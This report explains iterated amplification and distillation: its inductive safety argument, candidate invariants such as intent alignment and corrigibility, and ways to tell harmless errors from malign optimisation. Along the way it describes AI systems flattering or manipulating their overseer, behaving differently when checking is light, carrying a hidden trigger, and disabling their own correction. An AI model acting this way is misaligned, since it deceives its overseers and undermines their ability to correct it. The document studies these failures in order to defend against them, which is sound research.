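# Arguments that amplification and distillation each preserve alignment

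## The training scheme and the inductive argument for it

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems in rounds, in which each system helps a person supervise the training of its successor. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it between 2016 and 2018 to find a way to build systems that are much more capable than people but still aligned, meaning for now that they try to do what their operators want. The argument for its safety has the form of a mathematical induction. The process starts with a trustworthy person, each step preserves trustworthiness, and so every round produces a trustworthy system.

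### The problem it addresses

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. But nobody can take in everything relevant to an economic policy or the security of a large computer network, so a person cannot demonstrate the right behaviour on such tasks, or grade it without waiting years for the results.

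Developers who face such a task have two obvious options. They can train a system to imitate what an expert would do. This is fairly safe because the system stays within the range of known human behaviour, but for the same reason it won't get much better than the expert. Or they can pick a measurable outcome that correlates with what they want and optimise for it. The system may then find strategies that no person would have thought of, some of which will raise the measure without achieving what the developers want. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises the ratings may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

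Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, treats these two options as the ends of a spectrum. Cotra asks how developers could build an aligned agent far more capable than the best humans if they can only align agents that narrowly copy human behaviour. Christiano's answer is to keep the imitation but improve what the system imitates.

### One round, worked through

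The scheme has two parties. The overseer, H, is the person whose judgment supplies the training signal. The assistant, A[n], is the model that round n produces, and the overseer can call on many copies of it at once. Amplification means combining the two into a slower but more capable system, written Amplify(H, A[n]). Distillation means training one fast model to reproduce what that combined system does. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round, and Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, states the recursion compactly:

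A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the same person in every round. Only the help gets better.

Suppose H is a company's lawyer who has to say which part of a long supply contract could cost the company the most. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the question is what the largest risks are in carrying out the design described in a hundred-page document. They observe that a person can often break such a question into parts without having read the whole document.

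In the amplification step, the lawyer splits her question about the contract into smaller ones: which clauses cap the supplier's liability and at what sum, what happens if a delivery is late, and whether the supplier can raise prices after signing. She sends each to a separate copy of A[0], which reads the relevant pages and answers. She learns from one answer that the cap excludes late deliveries, so she asks a follow-up about the remedy for those. She also checks a page or two herself, then weighs the answers against each other and writes her review. In the distillation step, engineers collect many such questions with their finished reviews and train a new model, A[1], to produce the review directly from the contract and the question.

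A[1] does not have to split anything up. The decomposition serves only to produce training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to generally reach its answers another way. Training checks only whether the reviews agree, not how the model arrives at them. Because a person can't supply enough examples, Christiano and colleagues also train another model to predict the overseer's subquestions and final answers, which generates the assistant's training data. An argument that copying is safe has to cover this copy of the overseer as well.

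In the next round the lawyer has A[1] to help her, so she can delegate questions as large as her original one, such as a full review of each of the supplier's other contracts. If she consults k copies per task and every copy is perfect, A[n] does the work of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ people. With ten copies per task, that is 11 people after one round and 1,111 after three. No real model will match this exactly, because it has to do in seconds what the imagined team has plenty of time to do. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which a large enough tree of people could play perfectly by going through every line, though no trained model could play that way.

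The scheme doesn't need a capable first assistant, although Cotra assumes for her example that A[0] already works at nearly human level. Christiano and colleagues begin with a model that answers at random. The overseer gets nothing useful from it and answers the easy questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers and can then give some help with slightly harder questions. The copies don't have to work together efficiently either. If ten copies together do a little better than one alone, the next model can learn from their better answers.

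The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves, a tree search uses the network many times over to find better moves, and the network is then trained to predict what the search would choose. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, stresses one large difference, which is that the rules of Go settle who won and so give AlphaGo Zero a clear external standard that keeps it aimed at winning. A contract review has no such standard. What counts as a good review is implicit in the questions the lawyer asks and in how she weighs the answers. The scheme can therefore be used for tasks that nobody can score, but nothing outside the loop will correct it if it drifts.

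### How far the proposal has got

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding shortest paths in a graph and applying a permutation many times. A hand-written program stood in for the human overseer. For the permutations, it mostly needed to know that applying one 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. They queried this program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas supervised learning on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The assistants still learned almost as quickly as with supervised learning, but used about twice the computation per question. So the loop can be stable without an external objective, at least on toy problems like these. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also measured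 only accuracy, so they provide no evidence that honesty or good intent survives a round.

Christiano never presented the scheme as finished. In slides from January 2017, he named the training procedure "hopefully_aligned_agent" (Christiano, 2017), and his later sequence of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, describes an outline that can take different algorithms. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the idea as "in its very early stages" and assumes that people can break a piece of a task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances of the task themselves. Some years later, in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, a reader asked whether Christiano had moved to something else. He replied that he still found it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had really fleshed it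 out. He added that the capability of the models now seemed to limit how large the implicit tree of helpers could grow.

Current training shares this structure when developers train models on answers that an earlier model reached with more time, search or tools, and when they use models to help grade the answers that newer models learn from. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, distillation can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs.

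### The argument in five premises

This report uses "the invariant", or simply "the property", to mean whatever must hold at the start and still hold after every round. It might be alignment in the loose sense above, or something narrower. The argument needs five premises.

1. The starting overseer H and the starting assistant A[0] have the property.
2. Amplification keeps it: if H and A[n] have the property, so does Amplify(H, A[n]).
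3. Distillation keeps it: if Amplify(H, A[n]) has the property, so does A[n+1], the model trained to reproduce it.
4. The losses in (2) and (3) stay small over as many rounds as the training takes.
5. Having the property at the end is good enough.

The conclusion follows by induction. By (1), H and A[0] have the property, so by (2) the lawyer working with copies of A[0] has it, and by (3) so does A[1]. H and A[1] then meet the condition of (2), so the same steps apply to A[2] and every later model. If (2) and (3) held without exception, (4) would be unnecessary. But real training produces imperfect copies, so realistic versions of (2) and (3) have to allow for some loss of the property at each step, and (4) is the claim that these losses don't add up until the property is gone. Premise (5) connects a fact about the last model to what people wanted from it.

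Cotra's summary lists three conditions, which she regards as necessary but probably not sufficient. Two are (2) and (3), and the third is that at least some human experts can go on amplifying until they reach arbitrarily high ability. The third is not among the five because it concerns how capable the result is, and a scheme that stalled at a modest level could still be safe.

All five have to hold together, and the contract example shows how each could fail alone. If the supplier is secretly paying the lawyer, every assistant learns from slanted reviews, and faithful copying preserves the slant. If each copy sees only two pages, honest answers might combine into advice that none of the copies, and perhaps not even the lawyer, would have endorsed after reading the whole contract. A[1] might match every review in its training data because it has learned what pleases the lawyer, then behave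 differently on a contract that she can't check. A slight loss of candour may be tolerable in one round but not when repeated over fifty. And an assistant could sincerely try to protect the company in every round and still be wrong about what the company cares about.

If one premise failed, the argument would no longer give a reason to think the final system is aligned, though the system still could be. Strength in the other premises can't make up for this, since even perfect distillation doesn't help if the overseer is corrupted. Christiano expected almost all of the difficulty to turn out to lie in either amplification or distillation.

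### Why an induction at all

In a 2017 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a persistent critic of the scheme, Christiano explained why it aligns a long chain of systems when only the last one matters. The goal, he wrote, is "to maintain alignment as an inductive invariant", rather than to inject it abruptly into an extremely powerful system. His example is that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Capability grows more or less continuously under gradient descent, which trains neural networks by small corrections, so the gap between the smartest system that people already trust and the one they are training stays small. In the preface to his sequence, he similarly writes that at every point, a team of the smartest agents trained so far should be a suitable overseer for a slightly smarter successor.

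A[n+1] is more capable than A[n], but its supervisor is the lawyer working with many copies of A[n] and plenty of time. A[n+1] is only a fast approximation of that team. In the toy experiments, the assistant always scored below the amplified system it was learning to imitate. If this holds in general, the supervisor is always more capable than the system it trains and may be able to notice that system's mistakes.

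Buck Shlegeris, Christiano's co-author on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned system at 199 would be useful, but that anyone is unlikely to have one. On this view, a learner powerful enough to produce even a weak aligned assistant is already powerful enough to develop dangerous goals of its own, so the inductive argument fails at its first step. Christiano answered that the first assistants would resemble the AI systems that existed at the time, so anyone who held this view should be able to say what those systems could not be used to do.

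I think the small gap helps the argument, though less than the illustration suggests. It makes (2) and (3) easier to believe for any single round, because the student is never far beyond the overseer's understanding. It doesn't support (1), because the first case of an induction has to be established separately. It also makes the argument depend more on (4), since smaller steps mean more rounds to reach a given level of ability, and some alignment could be lost in each round.

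## Choosing the property that must survive every round

The five premises all refer to "the property" without specifying it. The choice is hard because a property that makes one premise easy to believe often makes another hard to believe. For example, the lawyer has the property "writes its reviews in English", her copies would almost certainly keep it through fifty rounds, and anyone can check it by reading a page, but it is no reason to trust a system with a contract. "Never gives advice that costs the company money" would be well worth having, but it isn't true of the lawyer herself, so the induction could not start.

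A usable invariant must be true at the start, survive both amplification and distillation, and be worth having at the end. These three requirements come from the argument's premises. People must also be able to check, at least roughly, whether a given system has the property. An induction can be valid without such a check, but then a developer in round seven can't find out that something went wrong in round six.

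### Trying to do what the operator wants

The best-known candidate is the loose sense of alignment used so far, which Christiano defined in April 2018. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He repeated this definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, and called it intent alignment. In the training scheme, the overseer stands in for the operator, so both are called H.

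Christiano means the definition de dicto, which here means that A is aligned if it aims to get whatever H wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to get what H wants. On the de re reading, A would have to aim at the specific thing H wants, which is oranges, so it is misaligned. Christiano granted that one could defend the de re reading, but he liked it less because it brings in many further problems. On his reading, an aligned assistant can also misjudge whether to check with H about the fruit. It decides by guessing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be.

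The definition therefore leaves out knowledge and skill. An aligned assistant may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. Learning more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Leaving out knowledge and skill suits distillation, since the student is usually worse at the job than the team it copies. If the invariant included "finds the costliest clause", the first round would probably break it. With intent as the invariant, A[1] can overlook the clause on late deliveries and keep the property, provided it was trying to find what the lawyer wanted it to find.

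Christiano notes, though, that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a system is aligned with H if it can't recognise or communicate with H. This is a problem at the start of the induction, because in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues A[0] answered at random and so wasn't trying to do anything. The argument could begin at the first round where the model can meaningfully be described as trying to do something, but that leaves out the rounds in which it acquires whatever motives it has. Or it could begin from a weaker condition that random answers meet, such as being benign, meaning not optimised toward ends that conflict with what people want.

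### Two imprecise terms

Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. He expected it to correspond to some more precise concept, which might become clear only after a lot more research.

One difficulty is determining what a system is "trying" to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with its training objective. Evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximise it. By the same reasoning, rewarding A[1] for matching the lawyer's reviews does not establish that A[1] is trying to match them, let alone trying to help her.

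Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, pressed this point in the discussion of the definition. She gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the system's assumptions about human behaviour are poor, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it. Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from optimising for something unrelated. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defends Christiano's definition, replied that most cases are fairly clear given all the information about them. He thought the learner she described was not intent aligned, though he could see that the distinction was fuzzy.

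Christiano thought "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying". He uses the phrase to mean an idealisation that is hard to define. If a helper fails to mention a crucial consideration that would have changed H's mind, it has made a mistake about what H wants, whatever H asked for. To him, putting "truly" before "values" only adds emphasis. Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, answered that most people take both "wants" and "values" to mean what someone currently thinks they want, so they would keep misunderstanding Christiano.

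Vagueness causes more trouble in an induction than in ordinary talk. People can usually agree whether a particular employee is loyal without defining loyalty. But if each round can move a system slightly within a grey area, fifty rounds might leave it misaligned, and nobody could identify the round where it stopped being aligned.

### When an aligned system builds an unaligned one

Christiano's definition allows an aligned assistant to make mistakes, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. For most assistants this would be a remote possibility, but in iterated amplification every round consists of building another AI. Suppose the lawyer and all her copies of A[3] are intent aligned. They want A[4] to be aligned too, because that is what the company wants, but they could still fail, just as they could review a contract badly while trying to review it well.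 Building an aligned A[4] also requires competence, which the definition deliberately leaves out.

One could strengthen the invariant to "is intent aligned and able to produce a successor with this same property". The step from one round to the next then holds by definition. But the base case now requires the people who start the process to already know how to train an aligned model that can in turn help train another, which is most of what the research was supposed to find out.

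The better repair is to keep the simpler invariant and establish premise (3) separately, from facts about the training process. The teacher's good intentions then give only some assurance that the examples are well meant and that nobody on the team will knowingly pass a bad student. Whether A[4] acquires the intention still depends on the data, the optimisation and the tests.

Amplification raises a related problem. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a person who really wants to help H, with access to a superintelligent question-answering system, an oracle. The imitation isn't careful enough and asks a question that causes the oracle to optimise for something harmful. Shah called this a failure of competence, since the imitation didn't want or foresee the result. Dai thought it was also a failure of motivation, because once the oracle starts optimising for the harmful thing, the system as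 a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah then said that he wouldn't ascribe a single motivation to a system made of several agents, but Dai pointed out that amplification produces such systems.

Christiano answered that the oracle is not aligned on questions that trigger harmful optimisation, and the pair is not aligned in situations where the person would ask them. For systems whose parts try to do different things, he suggested requiring that H want everything the system is trying to do, though he didn't think this wording was great either. Shah said he approximately agreed and withdrew his blanket statement about systems of several agents. Dai observed that alignment then seems to be a property of a system and a situation together, and asked when anyone could call a system itself aligned.

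The claim "A[3] is aligned" is incomplete unless we specify which inputs it covers. If a lawyer has only ever asked A[3] about supply contracts, and in the next round she uses it to help judge a merger, the induction needs A[3] to be aligned on questions about mergers.

### Help that depends on pay or supervision

Christiano's wording also covers an AI that helps H only as a means to some other end. An AI that cares only about paperclips might take a job with H to earn money for them. While it holds the job, it is trying to do what H wants. So is a system that helps only because it expects H to inspect its work. Both differ from a system whose own goal is to get H what H wants.

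There is a serious case for accepting AI systems that don't share people's aims, because people might still do well out of them. The argument is that agents with different goals can live together under a system of law, and that a very capable AI might get more of what it wants from high wages than from a risky attempt to seize power. The argument also holds that AIs would have a reason to support rules that protect the weak, since they would one day become obsolete themselves.

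Help that depends on incentives is still a poor invariant, because wages, laws and inspections are part of the system's surroundings, which the training scheme changes in every round. In round one, the lawyer can reread the contract and catch a slanted review. By round five, she may be able to check A[5] only with the help of earlier assistants, which may themselves be helping only because of incentives. A system that helped because she was watching has then lost its reason to help, while one that shares her aim still has it. An induction that relied on hired hands would have to show in each round that the penalties and the chance of detection still outweigh the gains from cheating.

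Christiano's interview with Filan suggests how hard that could become. Filan asked why misaligned AI would be so much worse than a very bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was decent but that the difference was scale. He said that if machines do nearly all the important thinking, it is as though there were ten bad employees for every human. The machines might also have taken over the systems that people would need to hand the work to someone else.

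Unfortunately, distillation compares only the reviews, and a committed helper writes the same reviews as a hired one as long as the pay and inspections continue.

### Shah's case for separating motivation from competence, and Dai's objection

Despite these difficulties, Shah argued that intent is the right thing to isolate. He compared Christiano's approach with an older way of dividing the problem, which first defines the behaviour people want from an AI (for instance as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes) and then works out how to optimise for it. Christiano's approach first gets a system to try to do what people want and then makes it good at doing so.

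Shah's main reason was that this isolates the urgent difficulty. A well-motivated system will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. He too mentioned the unaligned successor as an exception. He also thought that slightly worse motivation might not matter much, whereas a strong optimiser can exploit a slight error in a definition of good behaviour and produce terrible results. Finally, people already manage the motivation part. Shah could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not a person working out the optimal behaviour for his goals. But he admitted that the approach was informal and that few people had worked on it.

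Dai thought the division could be useful, but he objected that it moves problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they sound less important. He had in mind the problems of helping people understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation. A sincerely helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or it could offer them philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

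Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people to understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that realising this was easy but thought that helping was much harder. He also asked how a system could recognise a high-impact action without already knowing what people value. Shah meant something more modest, like an employee's sense of which decisions need the manager's approval. Dai didn't think people were safe to consult. He compared a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs. He argued that a much more powerful system could corrupt such a person just by asking the wrong questions. Shah proposed gradually expanding what the AI does, with people deliberating at length before approving anything that seemed to have a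 large impact.

Christiano conceded that it was bad to set research priorities through a definition, and that he should not have justified his definition by calling the excluded problems less urgent. He still wanted separate names for separate problems, and he still ranked them. At the time, he roughly estimated a better than one-in-three chance of solidly superhuman AI within twenty years of subjective time, with misalignment destroying perhaps 20% of the future's value in those cases, or about 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective. Dai put the risks from misalignment and from the corruption of values on a par, each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period. He added that even a tenfold difference would justify about two researchers on value corruption, since he counted around twenty on motivation and none on value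 corruption. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

Within the induction, Dai's objection applies mainly to premise (5). Everything he describes could happen while every system kept trying to help, so intent alignment could survive every round and the people being helped could still end up worse off. Whether intent is enough without correct values is therefore a question about the end of the process. His point about unsafe questions also applies earlier, because an overseer who consults assistants all day could lose her judgment partway through.

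### Corrigibility and value alignment as alternatives

An obvious response to Dai is to choose a stronger invariant, value alignment, so that the system pursues what is good by the operator's true or considered values. Another is to require something more specific than good intentions. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano defines a corrigible agent as one that helps him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. The agent also helps ensure that his AI systems continue to do all this.

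The last item helps in an induction because it makes concern for successors part of the property itself. The conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 include a similar one. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates them, the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. But an agent can care about its successors and still be unable to build them properly, so corrigibility narrows the gap in premise (3) without closing it.

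Corrigibility seems to require little understanding of human values. Christiano proposes to get it from an "act-based" agent, which acts on its user's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses the off button, such an agent turns off because she prefers that, and it doesn't need a subtle theory of her values to work this out. Arbital's *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, gives a cruder example, in which an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that a user would not approve of being killed.

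An agent that shares the overseer's long-term values might also accept correction, but only as a means to those values. Christiano argues that a slight divergence in values would then make the agent and the overseer adversaries, because the agent would see her corrections as obstacles. In the off-switch game, an AI accepts shutdown because it is uncertain what the human's utility function is. But *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that this AI is already trying to optimise the human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is itself an unsolved problem.

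| Need | Intent alignment | Corrigibility | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True at the start | Fair: plausible for a loyal overseer, unclear for an assistant that answers at random | Fair: plausible for an overseer who accepts correction, with the same doubt about the assistant | Poor: people don't fully know their own considered values |
| Survives both steps | Fair: allows for weaker copies, but an aligned team can still train a misaligned student | Fair to good: includes concern for successors, but training may fail to instil it | Poor: a slight error can set the system against its overseer |
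| People can check it | Poor: the same behaviour fits different motives | Fair: people can test shutdown and disclosure, though not the motive behind them | Poor: nobody can state the standard in full |
| Worth having at the end | Good, if what the operator wants is good enough | Good: people can still fix mistakes, if they notice them | Best |

The "fair" rating for checking corrigibility needs some defence, because researchers disagree about what corrigibility includes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats honesty and the repair of safety measures as parts of corrigibility that go beyond shutdown. It requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, and it drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. A developer has to settle these questions before running any test.

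Some researchers have tried to make the idea concrete. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, including deference, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task, and ranks them strictly so that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training for corrigibility alone. It also reports that language models associate the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and balancing several parties' concerns, so asking a model whether it is corrigible would evidently be a poor test. The paper uses a new term, "anapartistic", instead. Max Harms, who developed the single-target approach, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs.

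Amplification can also undo corrigibility without any bad intent. Dai describes an overseer who tries to help the user by asking her assistants for a good approximation of the user's utility function and then for the action that would maximise it. Although each question sounds reasonable and each answer may be honest, the resulting action is optimised for a guess about the user's values, which is the approach corrigibility was meant to replace.

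Yudkowsky worries that in later rounds, an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. He would not rely on corrigibility unless people could formalise it and check it themselves. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle that it reconsiders. He gave maybe 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept people could state in advance. He also conceded that an AI that has to learn corrigibility may not apply it reliably, so corrigibility can't be the protection against unreliable learning.

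Christiano nevertheless concluded in 2017 that he should have argued for preserving corrigibility rather than benignity, partly because a good enough formalisation might be enough. Separately, he expects corrigible systems to correct their own small losses over repeated rounds. The two better candidates in the table are compatible, since operators generally want systems they can correct, and a system trying to do what they want will normally let them correct it. The most defensible invariant is therefore intent alignment over a stated range of situations, with corrigible behaviour as the part developers can test.

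One can accept this target without accepting the training scheme. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) distinguishes Christiano's idea of agents that do only what their supervisors would want from the proposal to build them through iterated amplification, and expresses doubt only about the proposal.

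## Telling harmless errors from harmful optimisation

An assistant that keeps the right intentions will still make mistakes. When engineers find that A[4] left a liability clause out of a review, they have to work out whether it did so by mistake or to serve some other goal. If it was a mistake, the induction can continue with a slightly less skilful assistant. If it was deliberate, alignment was lost by round four, and every later model learns from a team that A[4] has advised.

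### What "benign" and "malign" mean

Christiano calls the two cases benign and malign. In a discussion with Dai, he explained that malign just means "actively optimizing for something bad". A benign system doesn't do this. A system optimises for a result when it picks actions according to how well they bring about that result, and picks different ones when circumstances change.

The distinction depends on a harm's source, not its size. Christiano said that a benign AI might still blow up the world through incompetence. Dai suggested that an AI could not count as benign if it led its user to false philosophical conclusions, or let through messages from hostile AIs that did so. Christiano disagreed, answering that a window is benign even though it won't protect anyone from a sight that would drive them crazy. He also considered an AI benign if it tries to help its user think in the way the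 user prefers, even if the thinking goes badly. He left open whether "benign" makes sense as an abstraction.

Christiano concentrated on malign failures because they systematically favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, at the expense of human values. A tired lawyer's misreadings will sometimes favour the supplier and sometimes the company, but a bribed lawyer's errors all favour the supplier, which makes her more dangerous even if she makes fewer of them. Christiano also thought that malign failures were less likely than other failures, and that developers might be able to avoid them even in the worst case, whereas nobody can promise to avoid mistakes in general.

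Being benign is a weaker property than being aligned. A system that tries to do what a well-meaning operator wants is benign, but so are a spreadsheet and the A[0] that answers at random. The induction can therefore start from A[0].

Being benign, the weaker property, should also be easier to preserve. A student can lose the lawyer's aim simply by learning it badly, but it stops being benign only if it gains a goal that conflicts with hers and some ability to pursue it. Random copying errors will rarely produce both.

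But training errors aren't random, because training strengthens whatever scores well, so how reassuring the comparison is depends on what the training rewards. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* ranks imitation among the methods least likely to produce a system that works against people, because the model is trained only to match demonstrations. The closest thing to cheating is overfitting, where the model fits its examples too closely and does badly on new ones, which the article calls "a relatively benign failure mode". According to the article, there is still some risk that a model develops its own objective during training.

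The weaker property creates a problem at premise (5), because a benign system may be useless, or dangerous simply because it is incompetent. An argument that concludes that the last system is benign therefore needs a separate argument that it is also competent.

### Christiano's argument for benign reinforcement learning

In March 2017, Christiano used this property in an argument by induction about model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. The overseer scores the system's work, whereas in the imitation version she supplies examples of it. The argument has three steps, and the lawyer example can illustrate each one.

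The lawyer is benign but slow. Engineers first collect her judgments of sample reviews and use them to fit a reward function, a rule that predicts how she would score any review. They then train an assistant, A, to earn high scores. Christiano expected A to manage any task that the lawyer can do and the learning algorithm can learn, which would make A weaker than she is but much faster. This step assumes that the reward function stays accurate for reviews that A has optimised to score well. Predicting her scores for these reviews is harder than for ordinary ones, because a search for high scores also turns up reviews that only look good. If A learns to mislead her, a second model that helps her check the work may catch this, unless A can mislead both of them.

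The next step is robustness training, which is meant to keep A benign on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a model that does well on average can still behave arbitrarily badly on a merger agreement, or even on a small fraction of the supply contracts it trained on. In one method, adversarial training, testers look for inputs that make A misbehave and add them to the training data. Christiano didn't require A to perform well in such cases. It can be very bad at merger agreements, as long as it doesn't start working against the company when given one.

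This step assumes that training reaches the bad inputs, or that the model generalises well enough to handle the ones it misses. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes two gaps. Simply making acceptable behaviour part of the reward guarantees it only on average, and only while the inputs in use resemble those in training. A model that plans internally may also end up with a different objective from the one it was trained on.

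One example from the discussion of Christiano's work is a model that behaves well until it receives a signed edict from the pope, and then kills everyone. To fail this way, the model must be able to tell the edict from every other input. So the inputs that are hard to test are those that a model can easily recognise but testers can't produce, such as a valid signature. The suggested remedy is to find the part of the model that checks the signature and see what the model would do if the check succeeded. That requires far more insight into the model's workings than adversarial training does.

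The last step is amplification, which makes the weak assistant strong again. It relies on premise (2), here the claim that a benign person with benign helpers forms a benign team. Christiano also assumed that amplification adds more ability than training removes, and that it keeps working at every level of capability below the highest.

The improved team then supplies the rewards for the next assistant. Christiano admitted that he had formalised neither half of the induction, and that an agent that is benign only "with high probability" might become less reliable with every round. Even so, he thought there was perhaps as high as a 50% chance that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents. He named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty. One reader of his research agenda could see no path from current robustness research to a robust agent of this kind,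 even if researchers solved every problem they were working on.

Christiano also described a more efficient version, in which a single agent helps to define the reward while it is being trained. This can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Suppose A happens to give the lawyer a slightly flattering account of its own work, and she scores it a little higher. A now has an incentive to flatter her, and because it also advises her on scoring, it can manipulate her into rewarding flattery even more. Christiano suggested having the overseer sometimes work without A or consult an older version of it.

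### Why the same error rate can mean different things

Suppose each copy of an assistant answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 1% of the time. The lawyer puts the question to three copies and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly two copies are wrong is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0297%. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.0001%. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as a single copy.

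Now suppose the errors share a cause, such as a misleading phrase that every copy misreads in the same way. When one copy is wrong, all of them are, so the majority is still wrong 1% of the time and the two extra copies don't help. Even if only a tenth of each copy's errors come from a shared cause, those errors alone make the majority wrong 0.1% of the time. The independent errors add about 0.02%, so the total is roughly four times the error rate for fully independent copies.

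Shared errors are still harmless in the relevant sense, because they aren't aimed at the cases where they would do the most damage, as a malign system's errors could be. Suppose that the company has 10,000 contracts, of which 9,900 put $10,000 at risk and 100 put $10 million at risk, and that a wrong review loses the whole sum. An assistant that errs at random on 1% of them gets about 99 small contracts and one large one wrong, which costs about $11 million. An assistant that errs on exactly the 100 large contracts costs $1 billion. Both are 99% accurate, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

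Voting also gets harder when a question has many acceptable answers, as in a contract review. Christiano suggested that three agents discuss a question, each propose an answer, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. If one of the three is malign, the outcome depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal better than chance. In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree with each other at all, the bad answer can't be distinguished from the good ones, and no vote will bring the error rate below 1%. The three agents also need roughly equal ability, because a malign agent much cleverer than the others can propose something whose harm they can't see.

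The kinds of failure also differ in whether engineers can correct them afterwards. If A[4] misreads a new type of contract, engineers can collect examples of that type, retrain it and repeat this whenever the contracts change. A model might instead respond to an unfamiliar situation by disabling the process that was supposed to correct it, and a single failure of this kind would prevent engineers from using that process again.

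### Three tests

Engineers can begin by checking whether failures correlate across copies. If two copies each err on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 10 questions in 100,000. If they are both wrong on 600, most of their errors have a common cause. By itself this is weak evidence of malign behaviour, because copies of one model have the same training and so the same blind spots, which makes a defect a more likely explanation than a hostile aim. The test is mainly useful to the lawyer for finding which errors she can remove by asking several copies.

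A better sign is whether the failures serve a common end. Suppose that engineers examine 100 faulty reviews and ask which party each error helps. If the errors favour neither party overall, about 50 should help the supplier, and more than 65 would be surprising. But a bias can have a harmless cause, such as training on contracts that suppliers drafted, so the engineers should remove the apparent cause and test again. If A[4] omitted late-delivery clauses because they came in a confusing format, a clearer format should fix the problem. If the omissions stop but errors about price rises now favour the supplier just as often, the system has found another route to the same result, as an optimiser would.

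Outputs alone may not show whether an error is harmless or comes from harmful optimisation, because the difference lies in the model's reasons. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to check both whether a model's outputs appear benign and whether the model arrives at them "for the right reason", which means studying its internal processing. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a category that is easier to observe, calling an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Power is useful for many goals, so testers can look for attempts to gain it without first guessing the system's goals. However, they would miss an assistant that quietly slants its reviews but doesn't seek power.

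The most informative test is whether the assistant makes more errors when checking is weaker. Engineers could randomly assign contracts to strict or light checking, tell the assistant which applies, and later have experts audit both groups with equal care. The equal audit is needed because light checking misses more errors, and the random assignment because the easy contracts would otherwise probably get the light checks. If the assistant errs on 1% of contracts in both groups, it isn't exploiting the difference. If it errs on 0.2% under strict checking and 4% under light checking, it is responding to the chance of being caught. Laziness alone could produce the same gap, so engineers would still want to check whom the extra errors favour.

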